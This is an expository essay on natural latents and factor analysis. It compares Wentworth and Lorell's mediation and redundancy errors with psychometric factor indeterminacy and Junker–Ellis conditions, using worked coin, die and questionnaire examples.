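The theorem implies that the bias nearly determines the median. Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, as in the proof above, reduces the bound to 0.058, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias is about 0.04 bits, not far below this tighter bound.

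But the median is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since the number of heads in one is a good predictor of the number in the other. The median accounts for less than one bit of this and leaves about 2.9 bits unexplained.

The exact bias has the opposite problem. It has infinitely many decimal places and no finite number of flips determines them all, so its deterministic redundancy error is infinite. This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a die's bias as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". How much precision is reasonable is a trade-off. If Alice divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and takes the interval that contains the bias as her latent, the errors for two batches of 1,000 flips are approximately:

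| Number of intervals | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error for either batch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Finer intervals leave less dependence between the batches, but they also add boundaries, and a coin near a boundary is hard to assign to the right interval. None of these latents has small errors on both conditions.

Stochastic redundancy avoids the infinity but still leaves an error. Seeing the second batch after the first doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information about the bias. Longer batches do not reduce this error, because the second batch still doubles the data. However, the information that the batches share grows by about half a bit each time their length doubles. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent in the relative sense that its error becomes small compared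 with the shared information it accounts for.

### The die and the effect of grouping

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die shows why the size of the parts matters. After 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias, any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, so weak redundancy holds. Strong redundancy fails because a single roll gives very little information about the bias.

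One recommendation is to treat the first 500 rolls as one observed variable and the last 500 as another. The bias can then be approximately recovered from either block alone, so a latent that fails strong redundancy on single rolls can nearly satisfy it on blocks.

Grouping also affects how much the theorem can promise. The proof above needs two separate parts that are independent given the mediator. Two sets of 999 rolls overlap almost entirely, so they don't qualify. One can still prove a bound from weak redundancy by going through the rolls one at a time, but each roll then contributes its own error. For an exact mediator L, the result is:

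H(L' | L) ≤ H(L' | X) + the sum over i of H(L' | all answers except X_i)

where X is all the data. Consider a coin again, with 1,000 flips in total, and let L' be whether the bias is above one half. Any 999 flips leave about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about L'. A thousand such errors add up to 41 bits, which is useless as a bound on a latent with one bit of entropy. Two blocks of 500 flips leave about 0.06 bits each and give a bound of 0.12.

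With few items, grouping may not tighten the bound. For the ten-item trait, the weak redundancy errors add up to 0.05 bits, compared with 0.09 for the two halves.

Grouping items into blocks also makes mediation easier to satisfy, because only the blocks need to be independent of each other given the latent. Dependence within a block no longer counts. For example, if "2 + 3 = ?" and "3 + 2 = ?" are in the same block, their direct dependence adds nothing to the mediation error.

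Whether a trait measured by a questionnaire counts as natural can therefore depend on how a researcher splits the items. In the Rosenberg scale, the mediation error between the halves is zero when one half contains all the positive items and the other all the negative items. If each half contains some of both, the wording effects link the halves and the error is no longer zero. A researcher who reports that a trait is natural over two halves should specify how the items were split.

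The guarantee also depends on how the data is divided. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have agreed on a division, and a latent that is natural over one division may not be natural over another.

### Does a stochastic natural latent imply a deterministic one?

Deterministic latents give the better guarantee, but stochastic ones are more general and, according to Wentworth and Lorell, relatively easy to look for in data. It would be convenient if the existence of one implied that of the other.

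When the errors are exactly zero, two observed variables have a natural latent only if their possible values can be divided into blocks, with each value of X_1 and each value of X_2 in a single block, and X_1 and X_2 independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. Any stochastic natural latent consists of this label plus, at most, some noise unrelated to the data. The answers to the two-item questionnaire cannot be divided into such blocks, so they have no exact natural latent.

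Real distributions rarely have exact blocks, and on 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate version. The proof had to show that if a stochastic latent meets the conditions to within ε, some deterministic latent meets them to within a small multiple of ε. The coin example suggests this is plausible. Using the coin's exact bias as the latent gives stochastic errors totalling about 1 bit, and rounding the bias to sixteen intervals gives deterministic errors totalling about 1.5 bits.

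Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a multiple of 9. They first replaced the latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given X_2, which makes X_2 perfectly sufficient for it. Then they considered latents of this kind for which reducing the error on one condition always increases the error on another. They showed that any two values of such a latent that can occur with the same data are interchangeable, so they could merge these values until the data determined the latent.

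The first stage relied on a lemma from a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. By this lemma, the fresh draw increases the redundancy error by a factor of at most 9. To prove it, Wentworth and Lorell modified the latent so that it was blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors in proportion. They argued that when errors are tiny, KL divergence behaves like the square of an ordinary distance. Three steps of length at most √ε then cover a distance of at most 3√ε, which squares to 9ε.

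Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found that this step was invalid. The approximation requires the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be close to 1. Making the latent mostly blank shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their difference becomes tiny but their ratio doesn't change. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 might become 0.0002 and 0.0001, but the first is still twice the second. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10, and further work with Lorell produced cases in which the factor has no limit.

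This refuted the lemma but not the conjecture, since there might be another way to construct a deterministic latent. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, October 2025) proved a version of the lemma that measures the distance between distributions differently. That did not settle the question for errors in the usual sense.

The failure did not affect the theorem about mediators and redundant latents, or the necessity of redundancy, because their proofs do not use the lemma. But it removed the reason for thinking that Wentworth and Lorell lost no generality by switching to deterministic latents.

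Gillen and Harwood then looked for their own proof or counterexample. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood points out that three deterministic latents are always available, and that each fails only one condition. A constant has an error of I(X_1; X_2), a copy of X_1 has an error of H(X_1 | X_2), and a copy of X_2 has an error of H(X_2 | X_1). The smallest of these three errors is therefore always achievable with a deterministic latent.

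These three latents are not enough to prove the conjecture. Suppose X_1 and X_2 are strings of 20 random bits, with the first ten bits the same in both and the rest independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copies each have an error of ten bits.

Numerical searches were more encouraging. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) compared the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one for many distributions. The largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic total error they found was about 1.82 for variables with two values each, and about 1.79 for variables with three.

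Lorell published a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two variables X_1 and X_2 with finitely many values. It states that there is a deterministic function D of the data such that, for every latent L:

I(X_1; X_2 | D) + H(D | X_1) + H(D | X_2) ≤ C × [I(X_1; X_2 | L) + I(L; X_2 | X_1) + I(L; X_1 | X_2)]

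The left side is the total deterministic error of D, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of L. The constant C is the same for all distributions. It was 1,771 in the first version. Other contributors helped bring it down to 698 and later to 96, and one showed that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. Lorell expects the best value to be between 2 and 5.

The proof takes a different route from the 2025 one, and Lorell, who calls it too ugly to present, has not written it out in prose. The version that reached 698 uses *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that any function of X_1 can have with any function of X_2. A maximal correlation close to 1 means that the two variables share some feature almost exactly, which is what a redundant latent requires.

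The theorem bounds the total of the three errors, and a stronger version that bounds each one separately is false. In the two-item example, let L reveal the answer X_1 one time in a hundred and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 1% lower than that of a constant, and its stochastic redundancy error is 0.007 bits. A deterministic latent with a mediation error this low could not be constant, and in this example every non-constant function of the answers has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times as much. The ratio grows as L reveals X_1 more rarely.

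Another contributor has since proved a version in Lean for any number of observed variables. It covers weak redundancy, strong redundancy and everything in between, but its constant depends on the number of variables.

For now, the result is mainly of theoretical interest. If the errors of stochastic latents approach zero along some series of distributions, so do those of the best deterministic latents, so the switch to deterministic latents was safe in the limit. But with C at 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 0.96 bits. In the two-item example, even a constant has an error of only 0.32 bits.

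## How well a finite set of indicators recovers the factor

The trait in the earlier examples was either high or low. Psychologists more often treat a factor as a scale with people spread along it in a bell curve, and adding items then improves the estimate of the factor much more slowly. If the factor and the errors are normally distributed, two short formulas give everything we can learn about the factor from a set of items.

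### Adding up the evidence

Dividing an answer by its loading gives X_i/a_i = F + e_i/a_i, which is a reading of F with error variance v_i/a_i² = 1/s_i. Precision is the reciprocal of variance, so item i measures F with precision s_i. Before anyone answers, F has variance 1 and therefore precision 1. The precisions of independent readings add, so after all the answers F has precision 1 + S and variance 1/(1 + S), whatever the answers were.

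Factor determinacy, ρ², is the share of the factor's variance that the items account for:

ρ² = 1 − 1/(1 + S) = S/(1 + S)

The information in bits follows from the same variance. A normal variable loses one bit of entropy each time its standard deviation halves, and here the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√(1 + S):

I(F; X) = ½ log₂(1 + S)

Suppose every item has a standardised loading of 0.6, which is respectable for a questionnaire. The error variance is then 0.64 and each item's signal-to-noise ratio is 0.36/0.64, or 0.5625.

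| Number of items | S | ρ² | Information about F (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2.81 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.63 | 0.85 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 11.25 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 28.13 | 0.97 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 56.25 | 0.98 | 2.92 |

Ten items give only a rough estimate of a person's F. If someone answers all ten half a standard deviation above the average, the best estimate of their F is 0.71, with a standard error of 0.39, so a 95% interval runs from just below the population average to about 1.5.

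Strong redundancy clearly fails. One item accounts for 36% of the factor's variance and ten account for 85%. After the first item, the other nine add 1.04 bits of information about F, about three times what the first provides alone. Weak redundancy does much better, because the tenth item adds only 0.06 bits to the first nine.

Items with higher loadings carry much more weight because the signal-to-noise ratio s_i rises steeply as the loading approaches 1. An item with a loading of 0.9 has a ratio of 4.26 and carries as much weight as seven or eight items with loadings of 0.6. Even very high loadings, however, do not secure strong redundancy.

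*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post on finding natural latents that aren't known in advance, includes a numerical test on this kind of model. The test system has one normal factor and 24 measurements of it, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Every s_i is therefore 4 and every standardised loading is 0.89, which few questionnaires reach. The factor's mediation error was zero, its weak redundancy error was 0.030 bits, and its strong redundancy error was 2.139 bits. The formula above gives the same redundancy errors, as ½ log₂(97/93) and ½ log₂(97/5).

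The post describes the factor as strongly redundant when the noise is small, but the error in bits grows as the noise shrinks. It equals ½ log₂[(1 + 24s)/(1 + s)], which rises with s towards ½ log₂ 24, or 2.29 bits. This is because 24 measurements together have 24 times the precision of one, however good each is. The total information from the measurements also grows, so the error makes up a shrinking share of it.

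### Two halves of a questionnaire

Splitting the items into two halves is a fairer test than using single items. If the halves are equally good, the stochastic redundancy error, meaning what one half would add about F to the other, is:

½ log₂[(1 + S)/(1 + S/2)]

For 10, 20 and 100 items with loadings of 0.6, the error is 0.40, 0.44 and 0.49 bits. It grows with the length of the questionnaire and tends to half a bit. As with two long batches of coin flips, the second half of a long questionnaire doubles the precision of the estimate of F, which adds half a bit of information. The error is smaller in a short questionnaire only because the items reveal little about F, and it would be zero for items unrelated to F.

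A natural comparison for an error of 0.4 bits is the information that the two halves share, which the factor should explain. Since F mediates exactly, this shared information equals the sum of the information each half contains about F, minus the information the whole questionnaire contains about F. It also equals the total error of a constant latent.

| Number of items | Error of F for either half (bits) | Total error of F (bits) | Total error of a constant (bits) |
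|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.94 |

With ten items, the constant has the smaller total. A researcher who chose latents by this criterion would give every respondent the same score, even though the one-factor model is true by assumption and the items are decent. The factor has the smaller total once S exceeds about 10.4. With equal halves, that requires 20 items with loadings of 0.6, 12 with loadings of 0.7, or 6 with loadings of 0.8.

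This result depends on counting all three errors equally, and a psychologist could reasonably object that an imprecise measure of self-esteem is better than a latent that explains nothing. But Lorell's theorem on stochastic and deterministic latents bounds the same total, so the equal weighting is not arbitrary. The result at least suggests that, for a ten-item questionnaire, a true common factor can be a poor natural latent.

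### Three meanings of recovery

Whether a long questionnaire recovers its factor depends on how the error is measured. By squared error, recovery is good and improves as items are added. Half of a ten-item questionnaire leaves 26% of the factor's variance unexplained, and half of a hundred-item one leaves 3.4%. For long questionnaires, the unexplained variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of items.

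The share of information recovered also rises, but very slowly. With 10 items, either half of the questionnaire gives 71% of the information about F that the whole gives. This rises to 75% with 20 items and 83% with 100. Reaching 90% would take about 1,800 items, because half a bit stays missing while the total grows only with the logarithm of S.

In absolute bits, recovery does not improve as items are added. The stochastic error rises to 0.5 bits, and the deterministic error H(F | X_A) is infinite for any set of items, as it is for a coin's exact bias.

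These measures suit different purposes. Squared error suits scoring or ranking people, and by that measure fifty items are an excellent substitute for a hundred. The share of information suits judging whether a factor's flaws are small relative to what it explains. Wentworth and Lorell need absolute bits, because errors in bits add up in their bound on how much uncertainty about Alice's latent can remain once Bob's is known. If Alice's latent is F itself, that bound is infinite, so the theorem places no limit on the uncertainty.

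### Rounding the factor

Alice can get a finite bound by recording only whether a person is above or below the median of F. With a hundred items, either half of the questionnaire leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty about which side a person is on. But people on the same side of the median still differ in F, so the two halves remain dependent among them, and the mediation error rises from zero to 1.19 bits.

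The table shows the same trade-off for other numbers of equally large groups, again with a hundred items in two halves.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error for either half (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.94 | 0 |
| Two groups | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| Three groups | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Four groups | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Exact F | 0 | Infinite |

Of these latents, the one with three groups has the lowest total error, about 1.5 bits. Using many more groups raises the total, because once the groups are narrower than the uncertainty about a person's score, halving their width adds about one bit of redundancy error and little mediation error is left to remove.

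For the coarse groups, the bound is somewhat informative. Any exact mediator that Bob might use leaves at most 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 bits of uncertainty, out of one bit, about which side of the median a person is on. With ten items, the bound is 1.05 bits, which guarantees nothing because the latent contains only one bit. The median split also has a mediation error of 0.22 bits with ten items, so its total error is 1.27 bits, more than twice that of a constant.

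A normal factor has no good cutoff for rounding. Every value of F gives a different distribution of answers, but neighbouring values give nearly the same one. Wherever Alice puts a boundary, some people will be close to it, and she cannot determine from their answers which side they are on. In the foggy mirror example from *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, by contrast, all the temperatures on one side of the threshold have the same effect on the mirror, so merging them loses no information.

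### A trait with two classes

Now suppose that people fall into two equally large classes, and that each yes-or-no item matches a person's class with probability 0.8. If we code the classes and the answers as +1 and −1, each item has a correlation of 0.6 with the class, and any two items have a correlation of 0.36. The normal model with loadings of 0.6 gives the same correlations, so a factor analysis would return the same loadings and the same ρ² of 0.85 for ten items.

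The uncertainty, however, disappears at a very different rate. The table compares two one-bit quantities, a person's class and, as the nearest equivalent on a scale, whether the person falls above or below the median of F.

| Items seen | Uncertainty about the class (bits) | Uncertainty about the side of the median (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.40 |
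| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.000005 | 0.19 |

Uncertainty about the class falls exponentially with the number of items. In a long questionnaire, each extra item multiplies it by a little less than 0.8. Each matching answer multiplies the odds in favour of the right class by four, and each mismatch divides them by four. Matches are four times as common, so the odds soon become very large. Uncertainty about the side of the median falls more slowly, as the inverse square root of the number of items, because some people are close to the median and adding items doesn't change their position.

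Wentworth and Lorell's coin has the same difficulty. The median of a batch of flips has only two values, but it remains uncertain when the coin is nearly fair. Having few values is therefore not enough for fast recovery, which also requires a gap between the values where no cases fall.

With ten items in two halves, the class has a redundancy error of 0.24 bits for each half. Its total error is 0.47 bits, less than the 0.59 bits of a constant, even though the class is measured on the stricter, deterministic errors. With the same number of items, the normal factor has a larger total error than the constant. With twenty items, the class's total error falls to 0.13 bits.

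*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "determined by" to mean that the conditional entropy is close to zero, and notes in a footnote that this may not imply other senses of the phrase, such as the existence of a function of the data that equals the latent with high probability. For a latent with two values, such a function does exist, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits. With five items this bound is 12%, and a simple majority vote is wrong for 6% of people. With ten items and a coin toss to break ties, the vote is wrong for 2%.

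How natural a trait is depends on both the loadings and how people are distributed on the trait, and that distribution cannot be inferred from the correlations between items. It seems safer to assume that most psychological traits are continuous, in which case recovery of the factor improves slowly as indicators are added.

### Many factors fit the same data

So far, we have treated F as a definite quantity that the items measure imperfectly. But even if a researcher knows every loading and error variance exactly, many different variables satisfy the equations of the factor model. Psychometricians call this problem *factor indeterminacy*. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, says the statistician E. B. Wilson discovered it almost a century ago. Waller complains that few textbooks mention it, so many researchers are unaware of it.

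Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, gives the general form. Every variable that qualifies as the factor is the sum of two parts:

factor = F̂ + ε

F̂, the best linear estimate of the factor from the items, is a weighted sum of the answers. It has variance ρ² and is the same for every candidate factor. The remainder ε must have variance 1 − ρ² and be uncorrelated with all the items, but is otherwise arbitrary. (In the normal model, ε must also be jointly normal with the items for the items to be fully independent given the factor.) Adding any such remainder to F̂ gives a variable with the right variance and loadings, which is all the factor equations require.

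Adding items reduces factor indeterminacy because it raises ρ² and reduces the contribution of ε. Adding respondents does not help because, as Steiger stresses, the indeterminacy exists in the population itself.

Indeterminacy of the factor is different from uncertainty about the model's parameters. With only two items, for example, the correlation determines only the product of their loadings. *Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results* (1978), a review of both problems, holds that a strong theory of the subject can partly overcome uncertainty about parameters, whereas the indeterminacy of the factor remains a major obstacle to interpretation.

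### Resampling the factor

A researcher can make another admissible factor by drawing a new value F' for each respondent from the distribution of F given that respondent's answers. This distribution is normal, with mean F̂ and variance 1/(1 + S). The failed 2025 proof about deterministic latents began with a similar *resampling* step, but the new value there depended on X_2 alone.

The resampled latent F' has the same joint distribution with the items as F does, so it mediates exactly and has the same redundancy errors, and no test on the answers could tell the two apart. In Steiger's terms, resampling replaces the unknown remainder ε with noise from a random number generator. Without that noise, F' would be F̂, which is a weighted sum of the items, and Johnson proved that no such sum can be the common factor when every item has some error.

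F and F' share only F̂, since the new noise is unrelated to the old remainder. Their covariance is therefore the variance of F̂, which is ρ², and because both have variance 1, this is also their correlation. A factor and its resampled copy correlate at 0.85 with ten items of the usual quality and at 0.36 with one.

Someone who knows the copy F' would still learn ½ log₂(1 + ρ²) bits about the answers from F. This is 0.44 bits with ten items and approaches half a bit as the questionnaire grows. The reason is much the same as for the two halves. As an estimate of F, the copy has twice the error variance of F̂, because its own noise adds to the original uncertainty.

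*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* applies the idea to the data, so it is useful when there is no candidate latent. The method redraws all items at once, each from its distribution given all the other items, and takes the list of redrawn items, X', as the latent. If each item reveals a shared feature, the other items determine that feature, so the redraw preserves it and replaces whatever was specific to one item with fresh noise.

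The post proves that X' is *competitively optimal* when there are at least three observed variables, meaning that if any latent has small errors, the errors of X' are at most a fixed multiple of them. In the test with 24 measurements, X' had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, almost the same as the errors of the true factor.

This also implies that, for any latent of that system, nine times the mediation error plus seven times the strong redundancy error is at least 2.13 bits. An exact mediator must therefore have a strong redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. That is far below the factor's 2.14 bits, so the proof does not rule out a better latent, but it does rule out one with both errors near zero.

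### The worst case

Random noise is not the most damaging choice of remainder. Reversing the sign of the original remainder gives F* = F̂ − ε, a mirror image of F around the estimate. If a person's estimate is 0.7 and their true F is 1.1, then their F* is 0.3. The mirror image fits the model as well as F does, and the correlation between the two is:

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

In 1955, Louis Guttman measured a factor's indeterminacy by the minimum correlation between two equally admissible versions of it. This correlation is negative when the items account for less than half of the factor's variance.

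| Number of items | Correlation of F with its estimate | With a resampled copy | With the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Ward (1986), in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, relates these figures to reliability, the usual measure of a test's consistency. When all items have equal loadings and error variances, ρ² is the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for a test of that length. Guttman's minimum equals this reliability minus the share of variance that the test leaves unexplained. If two measures correlate at 1/3, the reliability of the pair is 0.5, so two admissible factors can be uncorrelated.

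The error terms are also indeterminate. Ward cites a result that, in a one-factor model, the minimum correlation averaged over the common factor and all n errors is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With ten items, this average is 0.82 whatever their loadings. Better items therefore make the common factor more determinate only by making the errors less determinate.

Ward advises at least six to eight items per scale, and preferably more. Six to eight items may be enough for reliability, but they leave a lot of indeterminacy. His illustration uses items with a reliability of 0.25, which corresponds to loadings of 0.5. Eight of them have a combined reliability of 0.73 and a minimum correlation of only 0.45, so two factors that each fit the items perfectly could share only a fifth of their variance.

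### What the minimum correlation means

The 1970s debate among psychologists about factor indeterminacy returned to an issue already widely discussed in the late 1920s and early 1930s, according to *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (Steiger, 1979).

McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, accepts the algebra but argues that a factor is one uniquely defined variable, even though it is unobservable and its numerical values are uncertain. Similarly, if nobody weighed a person last Tuesday, we can only estimate their weight that day, but they still had only one weight. On this view, Guttman's measure is inconsistent with the probability theory behind the model. McDonald wants to return to the measures that earlier writers used, and finds that they lead to no disturbing conclusions.

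Steiger thinks that reassurances of this kind understate the problem. The researcher has only the model and the items, and these do not single out one variable. Steiger especially criticises the defence that infinitely many further items would make the factor determinate. He considers it circular because it assumes that the unseen items measure the same factor. If a larger study confirms the loadings, the factor is exactly as determinate as that study makes it.

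If self-esteem is a trait that people have whether or not anyone writes down a model, then one of the admissible variables is the real one, and ρ² is a sensible measure of how well the answers predict it. If the factor is only whatever solves the model's equations, there is no reason to prefer one solution over the others. Indeterminacy is a problem even if the trait is real. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) treats it as a form of measurement uncertainty, which physical scientists are expected to report, and argues that it threatens the validity of psychological measurement because it makes the link between a factor and the concept it stands for less clear.

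Guttman's comparison is the relevant one for translation between models, because Alice's guarantee has to hold for every mediator that Bob might use, and the mirror image F* is an exact mediator. F* counts even though Alice's model does not contain it, because her model need not contain any of Bob's latents.

Still, it is hard to see how Bob would arrive at a factor whose remainder is the exact negative of Alice's. If their remainders are uncorrelated, their factors correlate at ρ², as a factor and its resampled copy do. For a ten-item questionnaire with loadings of 0.6, that correlation is 0.85, compared with 0.70 when the remainders are exact negatives.

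## When any large subset of indicators recovers the factor

Two factors that fit the same ten items equally well may correlate at only 0.70, but they can differ less as the questionnaire grows. With infinitely many items of steady quality, ρ² reaches 1 and only one factor is left. Although nobody can complete an infinite questionnaire, Junker thinks infinite sequences are vital for questions of this kind because the answers to a finite test generally don't constrain the latent enough to determine its form. He treats a test as the beginning of a sequence X_1, X_2, ... that its makers could continue by writing more items in the same way.

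In an infinite sequence of items, a factor may be recoverable no matter which finite set of items is missing, but not recoverable from some infinite subset of the items. This distinction is easy to miss with short questionnaires.

### Losing any finite set of items

A latent is *tail-measurable* if one can still recover it from the sequence after removing any finite set of items. Recovering it means estimating it consistently, so that the probability of an error larger than any fixed amount goes to zero as more of the remaining items are used. Junker had already made this part of his definition of a useful latent. In his view, the principle that an estimate should not depend strongly on which items are used is central to what psychometricians mean by a latent trait.

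This requirement excludes the trivial mediators. The full list of answers makes all the items independent, but if item 1 is missing, nobody can fill in the first entry of the list unless the other answers determine it.

Tail-measurability is also stricter than weak redundancy, which allows for the loss of only one item. Suppose items 1 and 2 are the same question asked twice, and the other items are unrelated to it and to each other. The answer to the repeated question mediates, and it can be recovered if either copy is missing, but not if both are.

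In the normal one-factor model, a set of items recovers F if and only if the sum S of its signal-to-noise ratios is infinite. If every item has some error, each ratio is finite, so an infinite S stays infinite after any finite set of items is removed. A factor that the whole sequence recovers is then tail-measurable.

### Two conditions on the answers

In *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models* (1997), Brian Junker and Jules Ellis showed how to tell from the distribution of the answers alone whether a suitable latent exists. They proved that an infinite sequence of real-valued answers has a one-dimensional, monotone, locally independent and tail-measurable latent if and only if it satisfies two conditions, conditional association and *vanishing conditional dependence*. Junker had earlier given a partial answer for yes-or-no items in *Conditional Association,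 Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models*.

Holland and Rosenbaum derived a property called conditional association for finite tests. Among people selected by their answers to some items, two scores that rise with better answers on the other items never have a negative covariance.

Vanishing conditional dependence applies to any finite set of items split into two parts. It requires the covariance between any score from one part and any score from the other to go to zero as one conditions on a longer and longer stretch of the remaining items.

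For example, two items with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36. Among people who gave the same answers to eight other such items, the correlation is 0.09, and among people who gave the same answers to 98 others, it is 0.01. In the one-factor model, the general formula is:

Cov(X_i, X_j | other items) = a_i a_j / (1 + S')

Here S' is the sum of the signal-to-noise ratios of the items whose answers are known. The covariance goes to zero exactly when S' grows without limit, and this is also when the items recover F. Yuan and Clarke, in *Manifest Characterization and Testing for Certain Latent Properties*, note that the limit is in the length of the test, not the number of examinees. More examinees make the estimate of this covariance more precise, but they don't bring the covariance itself closer to zero.

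The following outline shows why the two conditions are enough. Let the latent be everything that the sequence reveals about a person no matter which finite set of items is missing. By vanishing conditional dependence, the items in any finite set are independent given the latent. It remains to show that the latent amounts to a single number and that every item rises with it.

Suppose instead that people with one value of the latent do better on item 1, while people with another value do better on item 2. A researcher could use later answers to select just these two groups. In the combined sample, people who do well on item 1 would tend to do badly on item 2, which contradicts conditional association. All the groups must therefore fall in the same order on every item, and a person's place in that order is the latent.

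Junker and Ellis write that their theorem justifies one-dimensional latents in terms of "our intuitions about positive association and redundancy between observations". Positive association corresponds to conditional association. Redundancy corresponds to the other condition, because the rest of a long test already contains whatever two items have in common. Someone who knows enough of the remaining answers learns almost nothing about one of the two items from the other.

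This is redundancy among the observations, whereas Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy as a relation between a latent and the observations. The theorem connects the two by showing that redundancy among the observations produces a latent that one can still recover after removing any finite set of them.

But that latent can carry no information. A sequence of independent fair coin flips satisfies both conditions, and its latent is a constant. Junker therefore separately requires a useful latent to vary among examinees.

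A finite questionnaire cannot show that both conditions hold. The first thousand items might all have loadings of 0.6 and every later item a loading of zero, and then further testing would never recover F exactly. Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020), in *Reliability of decisions based on tests*, use the phrase "asymptotically empirical" for the status the theorem gives one-dimensional models. They list dependence on infinite events among the often unrealistic implications of latent variable models, and prefer to study how stable a pass-or-fail decision is when a few answers change. That is reasonable for someone who has to set a pass mark, but it leaves open whether two researchers using different models are talking about the same trait.

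### Two kinds of uniqueness

Junker and Ellis also find that the latent is ordinally unique, meaning that any two latents that meet the requirements rank people in the same order, though the spacing may differ. If F qualifies, so does a person's percentile rank on F. The reversed variable −F does not, because the answers would fall as −F rises.

A natural latent is unique only up to relabelling, so F could be replaced by −F or by any code that gives each value of F a different number. Ordinal uniqueness is therefore stricter, but only because of monotonicity, which Wentworth and Lorell do not assume.

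Apart from the ordering, both results hold for nearly the same reason. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, if infinitely many variables are independent, any quantity that can be recovered from them no matter which finite set is missing must be constant. Junker uses this law to show that independent items have no useful latent. The law also gives an infinite version of the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent.

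Let L be any latent that makes all the items independent, and let L' be any tail-measurable latent. Among people with the same value of L, the answers are independent, so L' must be constant. L therefore determines L'. If both latents are tail-measurable mediators, the same argument applies with L and L' swapped, so each determines the other. Neither has to be one-dimensional or monotone.

This version has a weaker requirement for Alice's latent, which need not be recoverable from each of two separate blocks of data, but a stronger one for Bob's, which must make every item independent of the others. It also gives no bound for a finite questionnaire, while Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to two blocks of any size and tracks the errors.

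### Keeping only an infinite subset

Requiring *every* infinite subset of the items to recover the factor is stronger than requiring tail-measurability. In the normal model, the stronger condition holds exactly when all but finitely many s_i exceed a fixed positive bound.

If the s_i have a positive lower bound, any infinite subset has an infinite sum. If they don't, there are items with s_i arbitrarily close to zero, however far along the sequence one starts. One can then pick an item with s_i below 1/2, a later one below 1/4, a later one below 1/8, and so on. This infinite subset has a sum below 1, so its items together account for less than half of the factor's variance.

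The bound can be low. If every loading is 0.3, then s_i is about 0.1 for every item and any infinite subset recovers F, although reaching a ρ² of 0.9 takes about 90 items.

The sequence s_i = 1/i meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. Its standardised loadings fall slowly, from 0.71 for the first item to 0.5 for the third and 0.1 for the ninety-ninth. The sum of 1/i grows without limit, so the whole sequence recovers F, but the sum grows only logarithmically with the number of items. A hundred items give a ρ² of 0.84, a million give 0.94, and reaching 0.95 takes about 100 million.

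The factor can also be recovered without the first thousand items, but roughly the next 1,700 together supply only as much evidence as the first item alone.

In the subset of items numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the k-th item has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/k². These ratios sum to π²/6, or about 1.64, so ρ² = 1.64/2.64, or about 0.62, even though the subset is infinite. The table gives ρ² for this sequence and two others.

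| Signal-to-noise ratio of item i | First 10 items | First 1,000 items | All items | Items 1, 4, 9, 16, ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 (loadings of 0.6) | 0.85 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/i | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1/i² | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

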